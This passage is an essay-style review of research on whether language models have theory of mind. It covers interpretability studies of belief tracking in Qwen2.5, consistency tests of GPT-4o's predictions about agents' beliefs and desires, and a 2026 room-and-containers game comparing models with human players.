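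Steele's group and Sahin's group agree that the models they studied select which version of a fact to report separately from retrieving the fact, and that the machinery for this selection is also used in contexts that involve no minds. Their results differ in some details. Control transferred least well from paintings in the companion paper by Steele's group, whereas in Sahin and colleagues' experiment it transferred to beliefs best from photographs.

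This shared machinery isn't enough for a model to pass a false-belief test. Steele and colleagues found the shared router in small models including Qwen2.5-3B. Yet Qwen2.5-3B's score on the stories about painters changed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last, so its answers depended partly on the order of events instead of what the character saw.

The companion paper also reports a result that casts doubt on using one question to stand for many. The researchers gave models a rule, such as that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, they could change the model's answer about an object's colour without changing its answer about who should get the object, which a different part of the model's state controlled. The two were less clearly separated in another model. But if beliefs work the same way, a model could correctly answer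 a question about what somebody thinks and then fail to use that belief in answering others.

### Jason's apples and a film festival

Muchovej and colleagues argue that the usual tests don't check for a causal model of minds, and they looked for one in GPT-4o's behaviour. Developmental psychologists designed their controls to rule out explanations based on visible cues that accompany mental states. They had no reason to make sure that a story was unlike anything the test-taker had come across. A model trained on vast amounts of text might therefore do well on such tests without a causal model that generalises beyond its training data.

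In the first test, a man called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. If he likes apples, dislikes oranges and believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket holds apples, he should walk to the basket. Otherwise he should usually open the box, which is closer. The researchers wrote out all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents, and asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open.

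GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a set of rules that combined beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler sets that left out at least one of these. By this measure its predictions were coherent, though under the full rules Jason goes to the box 85% of the time.

The next test matched each of Jason's situations with one that had the same logical structure but a different setting. Somebody at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. A causal model of minds should give matching answers in both settings, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48.

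The researchers also reversed the question, describing what the person did and asking for the mental state behind it. GPT-4o's answers about beliefs matched fairly well across the two settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but for desires the correlation was 0.18.

Finally, Muchovej and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's explanations fitted its own predictions. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason walked to the basket, and infers that he likes apples and believes there are apples in the box. Given those mental states, it should predict that he opens the box, so they don't explain why he walked to the basket. The researchers accepted any explanation from which GPT-4o itself would have predicted the action, even if people would have chosen a different explanation. GPT-4o still fell short of the near-perfect score that a single causal model should achieve. They conclude that it lacks an abstract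 and consistent theory of mind.

The consistency test is the strongest part of this case because it judges GPT-4o only against its own predictions. The comparison between settings is more doubtful because it assumes that walking 50 steps and waiting an extra 85 minutes deter people equally. I expect many people would take the walk more readily than the wait. The researchers compared GPT-4o with rules meant to capture human reasoning and report no results from people on the same questions, so we don't know how consistent people would be. A few disagreements can also sharply lower a correlation when most answers are the same.

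### How far newer models differ

Muchovej and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) shows how quickly such a result can become dated. Ackerman put 28 models into a text-based game in which characters enter and leave a room while objects are moved between containers. One character will have to name the contents of a container. The model can tell somebody something or ask for information, at a loss of half a point, or it can pass. If a teammate didn't see an object being moved, the model should tell them about it. If the teammate already knows, or if an opponent has to answer, the model should normally keep quiet.

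Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose at once, without writing out any reasoning. On questions about what *others* knew and wanted, the newest models matched the ten people who played the game. Adding irrelevant events made no consistent difference to the successful models' scores, but their scores fell when they had to follow more changes in what a character knew. We would expect this pattern if they were keeping track of the character's knowledge.

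The same models failed when they had left the room themselves and needed to ask what had happened. The best models succeeded at this too when they wrote out their reasoning first. People did about equally well on every part of the game. A person who can tell that a teammate has missed something can normally tell when she has missed something herself, so one question about a teammate is much better evidence of a person's abilities than of these models' abilities.

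Ackerman's game doesn't repeat the tests that GPT-4o failed. A model could inform a teammate at the right times and still explain Jason's behaviour in ways that contradict its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues have put their code online, so somebody could run it on a current model.

### Whether a different process should count

Muchovej and colleagues allow that a model's theory of mind could differ from a human one. They note that theories of mind differ between children and adults, between people and other primates, and to some extent between cultures. A model might have its own, which comparing its answers with people's would miss.

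I think they are right about this, since psychologists haven't settled what process people use. We also shouldn't disqualify a model's process just because it handles photographs and programs too. If Leekam is right, children understand beliefs through a general grasp of misleading representations, and we would still say they understand beliefs.

Qwen2.5's mismatch signal covers three very different kinds of record, but the model may still be limited in what else it can do with beliefs, which have effects that photographs don't. Alice's belief about the truck will lead her to Elm Avenue if she wants tacos and keep her away if she is avoiding Bob, and a phone call can change that belief. A system that could identify where Alice thinks the truck is, but could not combine this with what she wants, would have part of the ability that Premack and Woodruff described.

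I would count a non-human process as theory of mind if it worked for most of the things people use theory of mind for, including in situations unlike those in its training. One false-belief story is poor evidence that a model meets this demanding condition. Similarly, a driverless car can drive even though it has sensors instead of eyes, but an examiner who watched it for half an hour in sunshine would learn little about how it drives in snow, because its weaknesses may differ from a human driver's.

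Researchers could combine the two approaches by studying an open model that succeeds at Ackerman's game. They would use Sahin and colleagues' method to find the heads that register an outdated belief in ordinary stories, then change those heads' outputs during the game. If the model stopped warning teammates who had missed a move, the heads that produce its answers about Alice would also be guiding its actions, and we could infer more about the rest of its behaviour from a pass on the short test.
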